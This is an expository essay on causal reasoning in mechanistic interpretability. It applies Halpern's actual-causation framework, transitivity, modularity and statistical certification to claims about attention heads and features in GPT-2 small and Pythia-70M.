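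Even when units' effects simply add, whether a unit counts as a cause can depend on the threshold for the outcome. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are causes. If it takes 80, only the larger polluter is a cause, and if it takes 50, neither is a cause alone. The same would be true of two attention heads that add 100 and 60 to a score. Changing the threshold for an answer would change which heads count as causes, even though their contributions stayed the same.

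Finding a suitable W can also be slow. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is an actual cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Testing one proposed W takes only one run of the network for each replacement value, but for one head in GPT-2 small, there are about 10^43 possible sets of other heads to freeze.

### Chains of causes

As Mueller explains, Lewis instead dealt with preemption by counting C as a cause of E if a chain of dependences led from C to E, even if E did not depend on C directly. This makes causation transitive, so if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Readers of a circuit diagram may make the same inference when they see an arrow from one unit to a second and another from the second to the output.

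In a well-known example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive, because the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

Halpern's *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* gives a medical example that exactly matches the three-variable example at x = 1. Billy is ill, and Monday's doctor treats him. Tuesday's doctor would have treated him if Monday's had not. One dose is harmless, but two are lethal. Let h1 be the number of doses on Monday, h2 the number on Tuesday and y the total. Tuesday's doctor gives no dose because of Monday's treatment, and Billy is alive because he did not receive a second dose. But Monday's treatment is not why he is alive, because without it he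 would have received his only dose on Tuesday and y would still have been 1.

Halpern proves when dependence is transitive along such a chain. Suppose that on a given input, X2 depends on X1 and X3 depends on X2. Then X3 depends on X1 exactly when some other value of X1 produces a value of X2 that, together with the new value of X1, changes X3. In Billy's case, skipping Monday's dose leads to a dose on Tuesday and he still lives, so his survival does not depend on Monday's dose.

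He also gives two simpler conditions that together guarantee transitivity. X1 must be able to bring about every possible value of X2, and every causal path from X1 to X3 must pass through X2.

Mueller argues that dense networks will seldom satisfy Halpern's conditions. So many neurons influence the middle neuron that the first is unlikely to determine its value alone, and the number of routes around the middle neuron grows exponentially with the number of layers. The argument about routes is strong, but the one about shared influence overlooks that Halpern's conditions apply to one input at a time. On a fixed prompt, the middle neuron's other sources either stay the same or change in response to the first neuron, so overwriting the first neuron determines the middle one's value. A researcher can run the network to see whether the output then changes.

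Mueller also suggests that chains would be transitive if the middle link were the whole residual stream, because all the information passes through it. This satisfies only one of the two conditions. In Halpern's example, Jim plans to set off a bomb with his right hand, but a dog bites that hand, so he presses the button with his left. The bite changes how he presses the button, and the explosion depends on his pressing it, but the bomb would have exploded without the bite. The bite could affect the explosion only through the button press, and Jim would have pressed the button either way. Similarly, a neuron can change the residual stream slightly, and the model's answer can depend on the stream, even though no value of the neuron changes the stream enough to alter the answer.

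### What a circuit leaves out

If counterfactual dependence is not transitive, a search that keeps only units with a large effect on the final output will miss some of the units that explain how the others work. Mueller shows this in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had found a circuit in it for continuing numbered lists. The circuit included a sparse autoencoder feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into that feature.

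Mueller repeated the search, measuring each unit's effect on the layer 3 feature instead of on the model's prediction. He found features that detect particular numbers, later ones that respond to sequences of numbers, and still later ones that respond to increasing sequences. The search also returned features for citation numbers in square brackets, which may reflect the texts he used more than how the model counts. Including every local influence would soon make a circuit unreadable, so he recommends testing on more varied texts to remove such features.

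Following one route at a time has a different weakness. Hitchcock, in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (2001), looks for an "active route", a single path along which the effect still depends on the cause when everything off the path keeps its actual value. The boulder has no active route to the hiker's survival, whereas h1 has one in its direct connection to y. But suppose a unit A feeds B and C, and either B or C is enough to turn on D. As Halpern points out, D depends on A, yet neither route is active, because when we test one, the other keeps D on. Path patching one route at a time would therefore miss A's effect, although ablating A would turn D off.

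Halpern and Pearl report in *Causes and Explanations* that Hall responds to such cases by distinguishing causation by production, which is transitive, from causation by dependence, which is not. On this view, the question of whether h1 caused the output need not have a single answer. The frozen reading shows that h1 produced the output at x = 1, but the free reading shows that the output did not depend on it.

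### Does each part need its own separate mechanism?

Every reading that involves an intervention assumes modularity, which means that one equation can change while the others stay the same. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defend modularity as part of what it means for equations to describe distinct mechanisms. They argue that if nobody could interfere with one mechanism without changing the other, there would be no reason to count them as two.

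Nancy Cartwright, another philosopher of science, replies that many real causal systems are not modular. One of her examples is a car's carburettor, where the shape of one chamber affects several of the laws governing the flow of fuel and air. Reshaping the chamber to change one of these laws changes the others too, even though each describes a real causal relationship.

The dispute hardly matters for activations, because a program can overwrite h1 without changing the rule for h2. Changing a weight, like changing the carburettor, can alter several equations at once. An attention head uses the same weights at every token position, so changing one weight changes the equations at every position. GPT-2 also uses one matrix both to convert tokens into activations and to convert the final activations into logits, so editing that matrix changes both steps.

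Non-additive effects do not imply a lack of modularity, though the two are easily confused. In the three-variable example, a researcher can replace each equation separately, yet the joint effect of h1 and h2 is not the sum of their separate effects. The same is true of a forest fire that needs both lightning and a match. Either could have been prevented separately, and preventing either would have prevented the fire, but it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the fire the lightning caused.

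Because units in GPT-2 interact, a claim that a head "accounts for 40% of the behaviour" is undermined unless it specifies what the other units are doing. The claim that the head affects the behaviour can still stand without that detail.

A causal claim may be of little use if the effect changes with every change of background. Vaidvanathan and colleagues mention a study in which drinking alcohol appeared to cause infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and to prevent it in older ones. Both effects could be real, but "alcohol causes infection" would mislead anyone who did not know that the effect differed by age. This is a good reason to test a unit in several backgrounds. A unit whose effects vary still has effects, but a claim about them may apply only to a narrow range of conditions.

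### Five kinds of claim

The table lists the claims researchers most often make about a unit, the evidence each claim needs, and the problems that can invalidate it.

| Claim about the unit | Evidence it needs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| It is necessary for the behaviour | Ablating it stops the behaviour while later units are free to respond, with several replacement values and varied inputs | A backup that takes over, or damage that comes from the replacement value |
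| It is sufficient for the behaviour | Restoring or activating it produces the behaviour in several different backgrounds | A background in which it needs help from other units |
| It contributes a certain amount | Its effect in both the clean and the corrupted run, with the output measure and replacement value stated | An interaction about as large as the effect itself |
| It has a certain function | Its effects match specific predictions on new inputs, and the units that read from it respond as expected | General disruption, a hidden pathway, or a choice of tasks that makes a shared part look specialised |
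| Editing it will have a certain result | The edit itself, tested on inputs it should change and inputs it should not | Shared weights, other uses of the unit, or compensation |

A single ablation can fully support a narrow claim of necessity, such as "on this prompt, with this replacement value, another name would have scored higher than the correct one". It can also support an equally narrow claim that the ablation changed nothing.

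Claims of sufficiency vary in strength. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) criticises the older versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition for using a complicated condition to express sufficiency without arguing for how it does so. It prefers "strong causation", which Halpern and Pearl had proposed but thought too strict. Under this condition, the outcome must follow whatever values the other variables in W take. With h2 as the other variable, h1 = 1 meets this standard for a positive output at x = 1, because h2 is a ReLU and can't be negative. So h1 is sufficient for the positive output but not necessary. A single attention head is unlikely to meet the standard, because extreme enough values of the other heads could probably outweigh its output. For language models, a claim of sufficiency therefore has to list the backgrounds in which researchers tested it.

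A researcher who attributes a function to a unit also has to choose between descriptions that fit the same runs. At x = 1, h1 copies the input to the output and keeps h2 switched off. Ablating h1 with h2 frozen shows the copying, and ablating h1 while recording h2 shows the suppression. Neither experiment alone justifies calling copying or suppression *the* function of h1.

Single-unit interventions give the least support to claims about what editing a model would do. Mueller cites Hase and colleagues, who found in 2023 that the best places to change a model's weights are not reliably where causal tests locate information. One reason could be that patching changes an activation during one run, while an edit changes how the model processes every input and may succeed anywhere along the route the information takes. Mueller suggests that causes missed by single-unit tests might also explain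 part of the mismatch. Either way, a researcher who wants to know what an edit will do has to make the edit and test it.

### Statistical guarantees

Most of these claims are about many prompts, so they also depend on how well the tested prompts represent the rest. In July 2026, Asiaee proposed certified interventional fidelity, a method for putting statistical guarantees on intervention results. The researcher specifies the inputs and interventions that the claim covers, along with a score between 0 and 1, and the method gives a range for the average score over that population.

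The simplest range comes from a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. After n runs, the true average lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 2,000 runs and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.030. This holds only if the researcher fixed the number of runs in advance. In practice, people look at the results as they arrive and may stop when the numbers look good. For a range that stays valid under constant checking, the margin grows to 0.070. Asiaee's preferred method takes account of how much the scores actually vary, and it reduced the margin to about 0.005 for circuits in the IOI task.

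A researcher who scans all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and reports the one with the largest measured effect needs a further correction, because that head may rank first partly by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error probability, δ, by 144.

In one IOI experiment, Asiaee restored the outputs of three name mover heads in corrupted runs. This recovered 96.4% of the normal logit difference on average, and 110 runs were enough to certify a recovery of at least 90%. But when Gong and colleagues removed three name movers from the intact model, the logit difference fell by only 11%. Certifying that restoring the heads recovers the logit difference therefore does not support the claim that they are necessary.

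The average can also depend heavily on which interventions the researcher includes. Asiaee compressed a handwritten-digit classifier by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. He then swapped some of their activations between images and checked whether the compressed and original networks gave the same answer. When each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the network compressed with the best method agreed with the original on 99.0% of tests. With a 50% chance, it agreed on 68.9%. Both figures are sound estimates, but only the first justifies saying that the compressed network behaves like the original.

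Forcing the scores between 0 and 1 also loses some information. A patch that makes GPT-2 favour the right name twice as strongly as usual gets the same score as one that restores its normal preference. Asiaee defends this cut-off by arguing that extreme scores can come from unnatural internal states, but such scores may be the researcher's best sign that an intervention has produced such a state.

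Asiaee says that the method estimates a chosen quantity and cannot establish that that quantity captures the causal structure of interest. If a researcher ablates h1 only on positive inputs, every run shows an effect of 0. More runs narrow the range around 0 but do not reveal that h2 is compensating. The ablation has an effect of 0 on every positive input and 1 on every negative one, so its average effect is 0.5 if half the inputs are 1 and the other half are −1.
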